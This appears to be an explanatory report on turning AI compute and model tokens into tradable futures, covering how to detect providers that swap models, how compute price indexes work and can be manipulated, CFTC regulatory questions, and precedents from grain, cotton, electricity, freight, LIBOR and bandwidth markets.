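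The exceptions all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of one of the models. In the worst case, with long answers from the developer's own platform, the test caught at most 7% of swaps, even when a quarter of the answers came from the old model. A provider that is slow to upgrade could therefore go undetected.

Quantized models often pass as well. Endpoints that used 4-bit numbers failed no more than 1.3% of audits with short answers, partly because Mei and colleagues include 4-bit versions among the honest variations. But an endpoint that openly added its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A statistical test can't establish which changes are acceptable, so a contract would have to list them.

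Allowing for honest variation can also make swaps harder to detect. When Mei and colleagues adapted the 2024 test to accept the same range of settings, it caught none of the 10% swaps. The test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which ranks each of the provider's answers among about 100 from a reference copy, also caught none. This comparison comes from the developers of a rival test, but it shows how much a detection rate depends on the variation accepted as honest.

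The buyer of a closed model has no reference copy to run, so they can only compare a reseller with the official service. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers, which attract customers by offering models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 at lower prices or in countries where official access is restricted. They sent carefully chosen questions to 24 endpoints from three resellers and compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed this check and three more differed substantially. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

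These resellers are not typical of the industry. Of the 17 that Zhang and colleagues identified, 15 were run by individuals who did not clearly identify themselves, and four had closed by the time of writing. But an exchange might attract similar sellers if it let them deliver tokens anonymously.

### Fingerprints from inside the model

A provider that cooperates can supply better evidence than the text of its answers. The model calculates thousands of internal values for every token it generates. A checker with the same model can feed in the finished answer, recalculate these values and compare them with the provider's. Sending all the values would take too much data, so researchers have looked for compact fingerprints of them.

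*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 128 largest values from the model's last layer, once every 32 tokens, because these are the least sensitive to rounding differences between GPUs. The provider stores them as the coefficients of a polynomial. Each fingerprint takes 2 bytes per value plus 2 bytes for a number needed to decode it, or about 8 megabytes per million tokens. The checker accepts small differences and rejects larger ones.

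Ong and colleagues tested *TOPLOC* on three models of roughly 8–10 billion parameters and detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm. But Karvonen and colleagues write that *TOPLOC* uses one threshold for all models and fails to detect small deviations such as quantization. The two claims may concern different changes in precision, so a buyer who cares about quantization should test whether *TOPLOC* detects it on the exact model they plan to use.

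The fingerprint proves that the text and the internal values belong together, but does not prove that the model wrote the text. A provider could generate the answer with a cheap model, then run the expensive model over it once to get a valid fingerprint. This single pass costs much less than generating the answer with the expensive model.

*DiFR*, the shared-seed method of Karvonen and colleagues, closes this loophole by checking how the provider chose each token. The software adds random noise to the model's score for every possible token and takes the highest total. The seed lets the checker recreate this noise. Where the two choices differ, the checker calculates

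gap = total for the checker's token − total for the provider's token.

Rounding usually causes small gaps, while a different model or setting causes larger or more frequent ones. Given a 300-token batch from a 4-bit model and another from the original, the method ranked the 4-bit batch as more suspicious more than 99.9% of the time. Small changes are harder to detect on unfamiliar hardware. For one Qwen model, the normal differences between A100s and H200s partly hid an increase in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

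A second version of *DiFR* compresses the internal values with random projections and needs only two tokens to detect a 4-bit model. Like *TOPLOC*, it doesn't check how the provider chose the tokens.

| Check | What the provider supplies | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test by Gao and colleagues | Ordinary answers, about ten per prompt | Under $1 per audit in 2024, plus reference answers |
| Test by Mei and colleagues | 200 ordinary answers | Under 16 cents, plus 2–8 minutes on one GPU |
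| *TOPLOC*, by Ong and colleagues | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | One pass of the model over the text |
| *DiFR* with tokens, by Karvonen and colleagues | The random seed | One pass of the model over the text |
| *DiFR* with internal values | Compressed internal values | One pass, with 25–75% less data than earlier fingerprints |

*INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained with the help of computers the organisers didn't control, reports that *TOPLOC* checked answers up to 100 times faster than those computers generated them. A buyer can use *DiFR* without the provider's seed by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the random choice of tokens. But this tests only requests at that temperature, and a provider could treat those requests differently from others.

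All five checks require a copy of the model. They suit a contract on a named open-weight model, but they can't show whether an unfamiliar model is good enough to meet Xing's standard.

### Could a benchmark score serve as a grade?

A grade based on benchmarks would let sellers deliver any sufficiently capable model, so an exchange wouldn't need a new contract for each model release. But sellers would choose the cheapest model that passed. The three benchmarks in Xing's standard don't cover tool calls, where the Kimi vendors differed widely, so a buyer could receive tokens that met the grade but were useless for its product.

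The grade would also become outdated quickly. By Xing's figures, the price of output at the level of GPT-4 fell from about $60 per million tokens in early 2023 to less than $1.50 two years later. A contract fixed at that level would follow the price of an increasingly basic product while many companies moved on to better models. If the exchange raised the thresholds during a contract's life, it would shift money from sellers to buyers. The benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K2.6 scored 98.4% on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, so a better model could score almost no higher.

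Sellers could cheat more directly by training a small model on the published questions. It would pass the tests and might do badly at everything else. A provider could also recognise benchmark questions and send only those to a better model.

An independent tester could prevent the first kind of cheating by writing secret questions every month. Since some sets would be harder than others, the tester could run a fixed open-weight model on each set and require sellers to do at least as well. Results near the threshold would still be imprecise. On a new set of 164 programming tasks, the size of HumanEval, a model that solves 64% of such tasks on average would still reach the 67% threshold more than one time in five. A larger set would reduce the error but cost more to write, and sellers would learn from each month's questions what the next set might look like.

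A benchmark grade could help an index publisher decide which models to include, since one misjudged model would have little effect on the average. The grade is too loose for delivery, because the buyer would have to use any model that met it. A delivery contract would work better if it named an open-weight model and fixed the parameter file, the lowest permitted precision, the settings and a minimum speed. An arbiter could then check the tokens against a reference copy for a few dollars. A closed model would be a poor choice, because its developer controls the price and outsiders can't run a reference copy.

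The drawback of naming a model in the contract is that models are soon replaced. Artificial Analysis already lists Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, as deprecated and suggests its successor, Kimi K3. A contract on such a model's tokens might attract traders for a few months ahead, but probably not for the 36 months that CME plans for its GPU contracts.

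## Can a price index take the place of delivery?

Exchanges have avoided most of these checks by choosing contracts that settle in cash instead of by delivery. These contracts need no acceptance test, spare servers or arbiter with access to the machines' logs. But an H100-hour has no single price to look up, so the publisher of an index has to decide which rentals count, how to compare an H100 on a fast network with one on a slow network, and what to do with a price that looks wrong. An exchange would have to answer much the same questions to define the grade for a delivery contract.

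### How one index works

CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026) gives a complete formula. It is a draft from July that the company's oversight body had not yet approved, and none of the four US exchanges plans to settle on it, but it shows the choices involved. Every hour, the publisher would:

1. Collect posted on-demand prices for H100s in the SXM format from 15 providers, none of them hyperscalers, then divide the price of each server by its number of GPUs and remove duplicate listings.
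2. Average each provider's prices. Exclude a provider whose average has changed by more than 33% since its last accepted value, or differs from the median provider's by more than 60%.
3. Give every remaining listing equal weight, but cap each provider at 25% of the total and share the excess among the others in proportion to their listings.
4. Publish the weighted average, or repeat the previous value if fewer than five providers remain.

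This grade specifies the chip and the type of rental but little else. An H100 in a well-run cluster and one in a lone server both count, with no adjustment for network, failures or region. On marketplaces, CF Benchmarks accepts only machines that the operator has verified, so the quality of the index depends partly on the operator's checks.

The weights depend on the number of listings, not the number of GPUs. A cloud company that offers thousands of H100s at one price has one listing, while a marketplace with 60 separate machines has 60. The cap is meant to limit this effect, but the publisher applies it only once. Suppose marketplace A has 60 of 100 listings, marketplace B has 24, and three small clouds share the other 16. The cap cuts A to 25% and spreads the excess over the rest, which raises B from 24% to 45%, almost twice the maximum share.

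SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes nearly opposite choices. SemiAnalysis takes at most one price per provider each hour, includes hyperscalers and gives them more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces. It also designs the calculation so that a provider joining or leaving doesn't move the index by itself. (One way to do this is to measure each change only from providers present in both hours.)

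### Posted prices or paid prices?

Anyone with the same data can recalculate an index of posted prices, but large customers seldom pay those prices. The consulting firm BCG writes that listed prices rarely match transaction prices because providers negotiate discounts and long commitments privately. An index of paid prices avoids this problem, but its publisher depends on companies that agree to share their deals, and outsiders can't easily check the result.

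The three publishers behind the exchange contracts build their indexes differently. Silicon Data (2025) launched its H100 index with 3.5 million "pricing data points" from rental platforms, which could include both posted and paid prices. The index adjusts for differences between H100 configurations. Ornn uses only completed transactions, according to Chowdhry's *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts* (2026). Compute Desk's *What does a B300 cost?* describes indexes of private transactions, split by region and type of contract.

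| Publisher | Futures that use its indexes | Prices collected | Type of rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data | CME (planned) | Prices from rental platforms, adjusted for configuration | On-demand, neoclouds only |
| Ornn | ICE and Architect (planned) | Completed transactions | Spot |
| Compute Desk | Nodal (planned), PM MTF in Cyprus | Private transactions | Several; one-year reservations for PM MTF |
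| CF Benchmarks (draft) | None of these | Posted prices | On-demand, no hyperscalers |
| SemiAnalysis | None of these | Collected market prices, plus a survey of contracts for the H100 | On-demand and contract |

Adjusting for configuration makes rentals more comparable but requires more judgement. If a publisher estimates that a fast network is worth 20 cents an hour, it can record a $3.10 rental with such a network as $2.90. The estimate will go out of date when demand for large training clusters changes, and a trader who doesn't know the estimate can't reproduce the index. CF Benchmarks adjusts only for the number of GPUs, so its index is easier to check but mixes prices for better and worse machines.

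Even prices from completed deals can be hard to interpret. Compute Desk, which sells price data, argues that without shared price data, more deals only add noise, and that the B300 does not yet trade at a sensible premium or discount to the B200. Nodal Exchange calls Compute Desk's indexes "IOSCO-compliant", meaning that they follow the international securities regulators' principles for running a benchmark. Following those principles can improve an index's governance, but it doesn't create transactions in a thin market.

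### Do the indexes agree?

In late May 2026, Silicon Data put the price of renting an H100 at $2.64 an hour and Ornn put it at $2.63. But *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an unsigned online guide, describes a Bloomberg chart in which Silicon Data's index had risen slowly and steadily, while Ornn's had jumped to about $3.20 and then crashed. That jump probably explains the 63% monthly rise in H100 rents that Semafor reported on 26 May.

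If Silicon Data's index was no higher than $2.64 at Ornn's peak, as a steady rise suggests, the gap that day was at least 56 cents. On 730,000 GPU-hours, the choice of index would have shifted more than $400,000 between buyer and seller. Ornn's transactions may have reflected a brief shortage that didn't show up in Silicon Data's broader sample, or a few unusual deals may have distorted Ornn's average. The chart alone doesn't show which index was closer to what most renters paid.

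Prices for different types of rental can diverge for much longer. SemiAnalysis publishes a composite H100 price and the range that contains the middle half of one-year contract prices. From October 2025 to March 2026, the midpoint of the one-year range rose 38%, from $1.70 to $2.35, while the composite fell from $2.84 to $2.80. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise in rents to a rush for GPUs as demand for AI models surged.

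By February, SemiAnalysis listed on-demand H100s as sold out. In such a shortage, an index of posted on-demand prices can stay flat because nobody can rent at those prices. A company that still needs GPUs has to sign a longer contract at a higher rate, and its futures may not compensate it for the increase. CME's contracts have this weakness to the extent that Silicon Data's indexes rely on posted rates.

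### How much risk can a hedge remove?

Suppose an AI company needs 1,000 H100s for a month and buys 1,000 of CME's contracts, each for 730 GPU-hours. By the time it rents the machines, the index has risen by $1.00 per GPU-hour but the company's own rate has risen by $1.60. The company gains $730,000 on the futures and pays $1,168,000 more in rent, which leaves it $438,000 worse off.

If the company had known that its rate would rise $1.60 for each dollar on the index, it could have bought 1,600 contracts and covered the whole increase. Normally it can only estimate the relationship from past prices. Let *σP* and *σI* be the standard deviations of changes in the company's rate and in the index, and let *ρ* be the correlation between those changes. If the company buys futures on *h* GPU-hours for every GPU-hour it plans to rent, the variance of its cost per hour is

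*σP*² + *h*²*σI*² − 2*hρσPσI*.

The variance is smallest when *h* = *ρσP* ÷ *σI*, where it equals *σP*²(1 − *ρ*²). The best hedge therefore removes a share *ρ*² of the variance. With a correlation of 0.7, it removes 49% of the variance but reduces the standard deviation, which measures the uncertainty in dollars, by only 29%.

The last column below shows what happens if the company buys one GPU-hour of futures for each GPU-hour it needs, assuming its rate and the index are equally volatile.

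| Correlation | Variance removed by the best hedge | Fall in standard deviation | Variance removed by a one-for-one hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90% | 69% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 56% | 80% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 29% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 13% | None |
| 0.3 | 9% | 5% | Adds 40% |

A company that hedges one-for-one with a poorly matched index can therefore end up with more risk than if it had done nothing.

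A rough calculation from SemiAnalysis' monthly figures for July 2025 to March 2026 gives a correlation of about −0.27 between monthly changes in the composite and in the midpoint of the price range for one-year contracts. Eight monthly changes are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the composite is not the index CME will use. But the period includes a shortage, when renters most need protection, and futures on this composite would have given almost none to a company on one-year contracts.

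Hedging one chip with futures on another can fail as badly. The venture investor Tunguz reports that the B200's price on Ornn's index rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 about six weeks later, while its premium over the previous generation, the H200, rose from 28 cents to $1.80. A company that needed 1,000 B200s for a month and had hedged one-for-one with H200 futures on the same index would have been about $1.1 million short.

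CME's contracts should work best for a company that rents on-demand from the neoclouds in the index, because its own rate is one of the prices the index measures. Larger customers with reserved capacity would probably find a closer match in Compute Desk's one-year indexes. Even then, the middle half of one-year H100 prices ran from $2.00 to $2.70 in March, so two companies with the same chip and contract length could have quite different bases.

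### What the CFTC asked

In its August request, the CFTC asks whether any existing compute index is good enough to settle a futures contract. It sees potential benefits in compute futures. Citing the economist Federico Bandi, it notes that the price of compute reflects both the cost of data centres and the value of AI work, so futures could show what traders expect of the AI economy. Its chairman, Michael Selig, has stated that "America cannot win the AI race without a robust derivatives market for compute" (quoted in Larsen, Littman and colleagues, 2026, *Great Question. Let's Break It Down*).

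The agency's preliminary view of the present market is less favourable. It thinks compute may still lack the fungibility, standardization and liquidity that normally support a commodity derivatives market. It describes a fragmented business in which rates vary greatly by provider, region and contract structure, and dominant firms may have considerable power over prices.

Under Core Principle 3 of US futures law, an exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Under the CFTC's guidance in Appendix C, the settlement price of a cash-settled contract must be reliable, acceptable to the industry, publicly available and timely. It must also come from a cash market that is liquid and hard to manipulate.

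Compute indexes can meet the test of timeliness because their publishers update them daily or hourly. Public availability also looks achievable, since Silicon Data publishes its H100 index on Bloomberg terminals. Reliability is harder to establish when two indexes for the same chip can differ by 56 cents. Liquidity may be the most difficult test because so much trade is private and outsiders cannot count it.

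The CFTC therefore asks for figures. For each way of renting compute, it wants to know the volume, the number of separate buyers and sellers, and whether anyone publishes the price. It asks whether anybody has audited the data. To compare compute with other commodities, it asks about five features:

- whether owners can store it;
- whether a public record of transactions exists, and how much of the trade it covers;
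- how many producers there are, and how large a share the biggest have;
- whether units from different producers are interchangeable without adjustment;
- whether a price reporting agency or an enforced standard method exists.

The CFTC asks whether it should permit a contract that settles on data it may be unable to observe, verify or monitor. This is a problem for every index publisher. Regulators can easily see posted prices, but a provider can change them at will. Prices from private deals are closer to what companies pay but harder for outsiders to verify.

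Core Principle 4 requires the exchange to be able to prevent manipulation and disruption of the settlement process. The CFTC asks whether that should include an information-sharing agreement with every venue and provider whose prices enter the index. Under CF Benchmarks' draft, that would mean agreements with at least 15 companies. Core Principle 5 covers limits on the size of a trader's position, which regulators often relate to the supply available for delivery. The CFTC asks how to estimate that supply for compute. Larsen and colleagues consider the question unsettled, because compute cannot be stored and private contracts reserve most of the capacity.

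The request also covers perpetual futures, money laundering and customer protection, including what exchanges should disclose to traders about a commodity as geopolitically sensitive as compute. It proposes no rules, but Sidley's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) infers from the questions that the agency is prepared to follow up with regulatory action.

### How a provider or trader could move an index

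The CFTC is concerned about three tactics: a provider could change its posted rates, shift capacity to or from a venue that feeds the index, or make or refuse deals while the publisher is collecting prices.

The first tactic could work under CF Benchmarks' draft rules. For example, a cloud company might have 25% of the weight in the index, post the median price of $3.00, and have sold 1,000 futures contracts. Shortly before settlement, it lowers its posted price to $2.10, then $1.50, then $1.20, one step an hour. Each cut is less than 33%, and the last price is exactly 60% below the median, so neither filter excludes it. The index falls by 45 cents, and the company gains $328,500 on its futures.

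If the company has GPUs free, customers will rent them at $1.20, and moving the index becomes expensive. If all its machines are occupied, nobody can take up the offer. Moving the index is therefore cheapest in a shortage, unless the publisher drops listings that customers can't rent. Stricter filters would help, but they can also make the index miss the start of a real price rise. If a provider raised its price by 40% because demand had surged, the draft index would exclude it until its price was within 30% of the median.

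Averaging is a simpler defence. According to a summary on daily.dev, ICE's contracts will settle on the average of daily index values. If the average covers 30 days, a 45-cent distortion lasting one day moves the settlement price by only 1.5 cents, or $10,950 on 1,000 contracts. An average also suits hedgers who pay to rent compute throughout the month.

An index of completed transactions is harder to manipulate, but a trader can still do it. Suppose the index covers 20,000 GPU-hours a day at $3.00. A trader who has bought 1,000 contracts rents another 5,000 hours at $4.00, which raises the day's average to $3.20. This costs $5,000 more than renting at the market price. To raise a 30-day average by the same 20 cents, the trader would have to do this every day, overpaying by $150,000 in total to gain $146,000 on the futures. With 2,000 contracts, the gain would be $292,000 and the scheme would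 be profitable. The exchange therefore needs a position limit based on the volume of trade the index covers.

But if the trader secretly controls the company that rents out the GPUs, it keeps the overpayment and loses only fees and taxes. The publisher therefore has to find out who controls the parties to each deal and confirm that somebody used the compute. Records of access and GPU activity could help. With cash settlement, nobody has to check delivery to the buyer, but the publisher still has to check the rentals that set the price.

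A provider could make the index too high without any false prices by selling its cheapest hours privately and leaving only expensive ones on the marketplace that the publisher watches. The publisher can reduce this risk by collecting prices from many venues, if they agree to share them.

Some index publishers also run marketplaces. theCUBE describes Ornn's compute exchange, and GARP (2026), the risk managers' association, reports that both Ornn and Silicon Data operate GPU marketplaces. A marketplace gives a publisher records that outsiders lack, but the same company may then supply some of the prices and decide how to treat them. An outside auditor should therefore be able to recalculate the index from the original records.

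### The replies, and CME's complaint

Two of the more than 100 responses to the CFTC favour using the existing rules. Lai (2026), in *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives*, reports that Ornn recommends applying current futures law so that suitably designed contracts can develop and the protections against manipulation remain. Srinivasan (2026), in *Hyperliquid urges CFTC to expedite AI compute futures and perpetuals*, reports that the policy group of Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange known for perpetual futures, wants the agency to review compute perpetuals case by case. The group also wants standards for settlement benchmarks, surveillance and risk controls.

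Both would benefit if the market opened soon, but their argument has some merit. Core Principles 3 and 4 already cover the dangers the CFTC describes, and regulators could learn more from a small contract with strict position limits than from another year of private trade. The case for waiting is that hedgers and speculators would rely on an index before anyone had shown that its prices represent the market. If the index proved unreliable, losses could also make companies wary of better contracts later.

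Perpetual futures require more caution than monthly ones. Buyers and sellers make regular payments to each other based on the gap between the futures price and the index, so an index error in any payment period can change how much they pay. A brief error has less effect on a monthly contract that settles on an average. CF Benchmarks mentions perpetual contracts as a possible use of its draft index, which it deliberately leaves unsmoothed so that traders can replicate it. Its safeguards against bad prices are therefore more important.

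CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, had complained of unequal treatment because Kalshi already offered a similar product. FutureSearch's *January 2027* (2026) describes one such contract, for the H200, that resolves on the monthly average of Ornn's index. Kalshi's traders therefore depended on a compute index just as CME's would, and the CFTC's questions about manipulation applied to both.

Kalshi's market was much smaller, which limited the possible harm. But the fixed payout made each contract more sensitive to a small error near the threshold. If a contract pays $1 when the average rent is above $5.00, moving the index from $4.99 to $5.01 changes the payout from nothing to the full dollar. The same two-cent move would change the value of a CME contract worth about $3,650 by only $14.60. Duffy's objection was fair on this point, but it supports reviewing Kalshi's contracts as carefully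 as CME's rather than approving CME's sooner.

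## Did other markets solve grading and checking before futures trading began?

The CFTC's doubts raise the question of whether a commodity must be uniform, and its price reliable, before anyone can trade futures on it. Most older markets had a written standard before futures trading began, but reliable checking sometimes came years later. Bandwidth failed even though it had one of the clearest units.

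### Grain in Chicago: grades first, honest inspection later

Wheat differs in weight, protein, moisture and dirt. In the early 1850s, each of Chicago's elevators, the tall warehouses that stored grain in bulk, sorted grain by its own rules. Buyers could not treat one elevator's wheat as equal to another's, and farmers had little reason to clean their grain. The Chicago Board of Trade, an exchange for the city's merchants, set citywide grades for five grains in 1857, appointed inspectors and began to measure a bushel by weight instead of volume (Pirrong, 1995, *The Efficient Scope of Private Transactions-Cost-Reducing Institutions*).

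The Board did this to improve the trade in actual grain. Its members had been making private forward contracts since 1848, and futures gradually developed from those contracts. According to a CFTC timeline, a state charter made the inspectors' decisions binding on members in 1859, and the Board adopted formal rules on deposits and delivery in 1865. Pirrong dates the first true futures to some time after 1862, so the grades came at least five years earlier.

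Honest checking took longer to establish. Elevator operators who received good No. 2 wheat could mix in cheaper No. 3 until the blend barely passed as No. 2, then return that to the owner. Under pressure from operators, inspectors sometimes certified outgoing grain as better than it was. Some elevators had equipment for siphoning grain back out of loaded ships and railcars. Eastern buyers stopped trusting the certificates and paid less for nearly all Chicago wheat, including the good lots.

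The best-known offender was Munn & Scott, whose founder, Ira Munn, had been president of the Board in 1860. According to American Heritage (1964), the firm finally agreed to admit the Board's inspectors in 1872 but asked them to visit its elevators last. Before they arrived, it built floors across the tops of several bins and covered them with grain to make the bins look full. The inspectors believed the bins were full until an employee revealed the deception. The firm had issued receipts for 300,000 bushels of grain that did not exist, about 11% of its elevators' capacity.

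The Board had tried for years to reform the elevators. Five partnerships controlled all 17 elevators, and merchants could not do business without them. Any merchant who secretly broke a boycott would have made a fortune. In New York, by contrast, railroads and grain traders introduced a shared grading system in 1874 with little conflict, because it saved both groups money.

The Chicago merchants therefore asked the state to step in, and Illinois took over grain inspection at the start of the 1870s. The elevator owners fought the new law up to the US Supreme Court, which upheld it in 1877. Pirrong writes that by 1875 buyers in all the major markets accepted a Chicago certificate as final.

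Pirrong also argues that traders saw the potential of futures only once reliable grading existed. His own history supports a weaker claim, because futures trading took hold in the years when inspection was at its worst. Rough grades were apparently enough to start with. Most traders closed their positions with an opposite trade and never received any grain, so bad inspection hurt them less than it hurt millers.

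A cloud company that assigns customers any machine from a shared pool is in much the same position as a grain elevator, because it profits from handing over the worst machine that meets the grade and it keeps the records. Similar fraud continued after state inspection of grain began. In 1963 a US grand jury indicted Anthony DeAngelis, who had filled storage tanks with water under a thin layer of soybean oil and borrowed against the receipts to trade futures. Sixteen firms went bankrupt, according to the CFTC's timeline.

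### Cotton: inspection at the moment of delivery

Other exchanges did less grading in advance. According to CME Group's *Midwest Grain Trade*, traders at the Chicago Produce Exchange, a forerunner of CME founded in 1874, smelled and tasted every keg of butter before they agreed on a price. The exchange added contracts for later delivery in 1882.

The New Orleans Cotton Exchange also had well-established grades, but nobody graded a bale until the seller delivered it. Pinzur (2021), in *Infrastructure, ontology and meaning*, writes that the buyer and seller each hired an expert to sample the cotton, and the two sides negotiated its grade. The contract named a single grade, called middling, but the seller could deliver any of nine. Every evening a committee used the day's cash trade to set the premium or discount for each grade. Pinzur finds that grading only at delivery, unlike in Chicago,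 hardly affected how futures trading worked in practice, again because delivery was so rare.

New York's cotton exchange revised its discounts for low grades only a couple of times a year. When storms damaged the 1906 crop, low grades became plentiful and lost value, but the official discounts stayed the same. Sellers delivered low-grade cotton, and the futures price fell well below the value of good cotton. Federal investigators published a report on the method in 1908, and from 1914 Congress used a prohibitive tax to push exchanges towards discounts based on market prices. An exchange that fixed the value of an H200-hour at 1.2 H100-hours would have the same problem when market prices moved away from that ratio.

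Inspection at delivery suited cotton because each bale stays separate, whereas a grain elevator mixes wheat from different owners. A GPU server also stays separate, so an inspector could test the machine the seller delivers. However, experts who disagree about a bale can take another sample, but nobody can test an hour of compute after it has passed.

The wheat that British importers bought from Argentina and Australia varied so much from season to season that a fixed grade would have caused constant disputes. Instead, the importers' exchange mixed samples from every arriving shipment into an average sample and rejected shipments that were substantially worse. A compute exchange could similarly judge each cluster against the clusters that other sellers deliver that month. This would catch a badly run cluster without requiring a committee to revise the speed requirements after every software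 update, but it would not protect buyers if all the sellers got worse together.

### Electricity has a grid operator

Electricity is a uniform product, and engineers had standardized voltages and installed meters generations before anyone traded power futures. Its price still varies by time because storage is expensive, and by place because full power lines keep cheap power from reaching some customers.

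The first US electricity futures failed even though electricity is a uniform product, and the causes had nothing to do with its quality. In March 1996 the New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX) listed contracts for physical delivery at the California–Oregon border and at Palo Verde in Arizona. It later added hubs further east. Trading grew for about two years and then dwindled, and in 2002 the exchange withdrew its electricity contracts. Prices at the delivery points were a poor guide to prices elsewhere, and many companies preferred private contracts. The western power crisis of 2000–2001 brought manipulation and extreme prices, and Enron, the biggest dealer in private energy contracts, collapsed in December 2001.

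More durable contracts settle in cash against prices that a grid operator calculates. NYMEX tried again in 2003 with futures on the western hub of PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States. PJM prices thousands of points on its network separately, and the hub price is an average over many of them. Companies can cover the difference between the hub price and their local price with a financial transmission right, which pays the price difference that congestion causes between two points.

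Suppose a power plant sells hub futures at $42 per megawatt-hour. At settlement the hub price is $40, but congestion holds the plant's local price down to $34. The plant earns $34 for its power, $2 on the futures and $6 on the transmission right, for a total of $42, less whatever it paid for the right. Without the right, it would have earned $36. Friedman has this arrangement in mind when he suggests trading a reference price for compute separately from the local differences.

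But the electricity market depends on PJM, the grid operator, which meters every large power plant, tells plants every few minutes to produce more or less, and charges or pays everyone at the prices it publishes. No one does this for compute. If a CoreWeave server fails, no dispatcher can move its job to a spare machine at Crusoe. Nobody sees all the transactions either. Variant also finds no equivalent to the grid operator and expects brokers to take over many of its tasks. Brokers can match buyers with sellers and handle collateral, but they don't control other companies' machines.

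*Could Compute Become a Commodity?*, a blog essay, is more optimistic about the kind of auction that grid operators run, where participants can attach conditions to their bids. An AI company might ask for "H100 OR B200, Virginia OR Oregon", to use the essay's example, and let the auction pick the cheapest combination. Such an auction could allocate different machines without treating them as identical, but it would not verify that the machines worked.

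### Freight: a standard voyage that few ships make

Like compute, sea freight cannot be stored, and no two units are the same, because ships, cargoes, ports and dates all differ. The Baltic Exchange in London therefore defines standard routes, each with a stated ship size, cargo and set of terms. Every working day, a panel of shipbrokers estimates what a charterer would pay on each route, and the exchange averages the estimates. The brokers must use judgement because on many days nobody hires a ship on exactly those terms.

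Dry-bulk shipping got its standard only four months before futures trading began. The Baltic Exchange started its dry-bulk index in January 1985, largely so that futures could settle on it, and the futures followed in May. Because the contracts settled in cash, no one had to inspect a voyage.

The futures lasted until 2002 but never worked well as a hedge, because they tracked an average over many routes and ship sizes, while a shipowner earns the rate on a few. Around 2000 the economists Manolis Kavussanos and Nikos Nomikos found that the futures removed less than a quarter of the variance in rates on individual routes, which implies a correlation below 0.5. Shipowners and charterers had meanwhile turned to forward freight agreements, cash-settled contracts on a single route or type of ship. These contracts still settle against the Baltic's assessments, and clearing houses now guarantee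 most of them.

Freight is an encouraging precedent for compute because it produced a usable index from scattered prices. But the early freight futures are a reason to avoid broad averages, such as an index that blends several chips. The Baltic also has advantages that compute indexes lack. Brokers arrange much of the trade and hear about each other's deals. Ships also stay in service for 20 years or more, so the definition of a standard route can stay the same much longer than that of a standard GPU.

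### LIBOR and onions: a busy market can rest on a bad price

LIBOR, the London interbank offered rate, was the main benchmark for short-term interest rates for decades. Each day, a panel of large banks reported the rate they thought they would pay to borrow from one another. The publisher dropped the highest and lowest quarters of the reports and averaged the rest. CME's Eurodollar futures, which settled on LIBOR from 1997, were among the most heavily traded contracts in the world.

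The banks also held positions whose value depended on the result. On 10,000 Eurodollar contracts, a change of one hundredth of a percentage point was worth $250,000. In 2012 Barclays admitted that it had submitted false rates, some to suit its traders and some to make the bank look healthier during the financial crisis. Other banks made similar settlements. Dropping the extreme reports had not helped much, since several banks could adjust their figures slightly and stay in the middle of the range. The last panel for dollar LIBOR closed in 2023, and most dollar contracts now use a rate calculated from actual overnight loans.

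A compute index built from providers' own reports would be vulnerable to misreporting, as LIBOR was. Heavy trading would not show that the index was sound, because LIBOR futures traded heavily for years while banks were misreporting.

*GPU compute derivatives are put to the test* (Wong and Graham, 2026) links the new indexes to past trouble with interest rates and onions. Onions are easy to inspect, but that did not protect their futures market. The March 1956 contract fell from almost $2 per 50-pound bag to 15 cents, and a government judicial officer later found that traders had manipulated the price downwards. Congress banned onion futures in 1958, and the CFTC notes that the ban is still in force. A scandal soon after launch could also end compute futures trading.

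### Bandwidth: a clear unit was not enough

In the late 1990s several companies wanted to trade capacity on fibre-optic networks. The usual unit was a month's use of a DS-3 line, which carries 45 megabits a second, between two named cities. Telephone engineers had defined the DS-3 long before, and a buyer could test a line by sending data over it and measuring speed, delay and losses. This made both grading and checking much easier than they are for a GPU cluster. Enron announced its first trade, for a line between New York and Los Angeles, in December 1999, but two years later the market had almost disappeared.

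Part of the trouble was technical, because a buyer needed a connection from its own network to the seller's, and arranging one could take weeks. Traders proposed "pooling points", buildings where equipment could switch traffic quickly from one network to another, but only some cities had them. The large telephone companies had little interest in joining a market that would make their lines interchangeable with their rivals'.

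The other causes were commercial. Companies had laid far more fibre than customers needed, and prices collapsed. Buyers who see a glut stop worrying about a shortage, which leaves sellers who want to hedge with few natural counterparties. An expected price fall does not by itself rule out hedging, because the futures price will already allow for it. The market also depended heavily on Enron, which misled investors about its network. Kenneth Rice, who had run Enron's broadband division, pleaded guilty to securities fraud in 2004. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Global Crossing, the seller in that first trade, followed a month later.

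These causes happened so close together that nobody can say which would have been enough by itself. The case does show that a well-defined, testable unit cannot sustain a market without willing suppliers and worried buyers. Compute had many worried buyers during the 2026 shortage, but a glut of GPUs could change that.

### Memory chips: exchanges kept trying

Exchanges have planned futures on DRAM chips since at least 1989, when the Pacific Stock Exchange in San Francisco and a new Minneapolis exchange, the Twin Cities Board of Trade, both proposed them. Prices were volatile enough for futures trading. Time reported swings between $3 and $30 a chip, depending on type and availability. A distributor interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Chips Could Become a New Commodity on Futures Markets* had bought 5,000 chips at $3.50 each on a Wednesday and sold them at $5 two days later.

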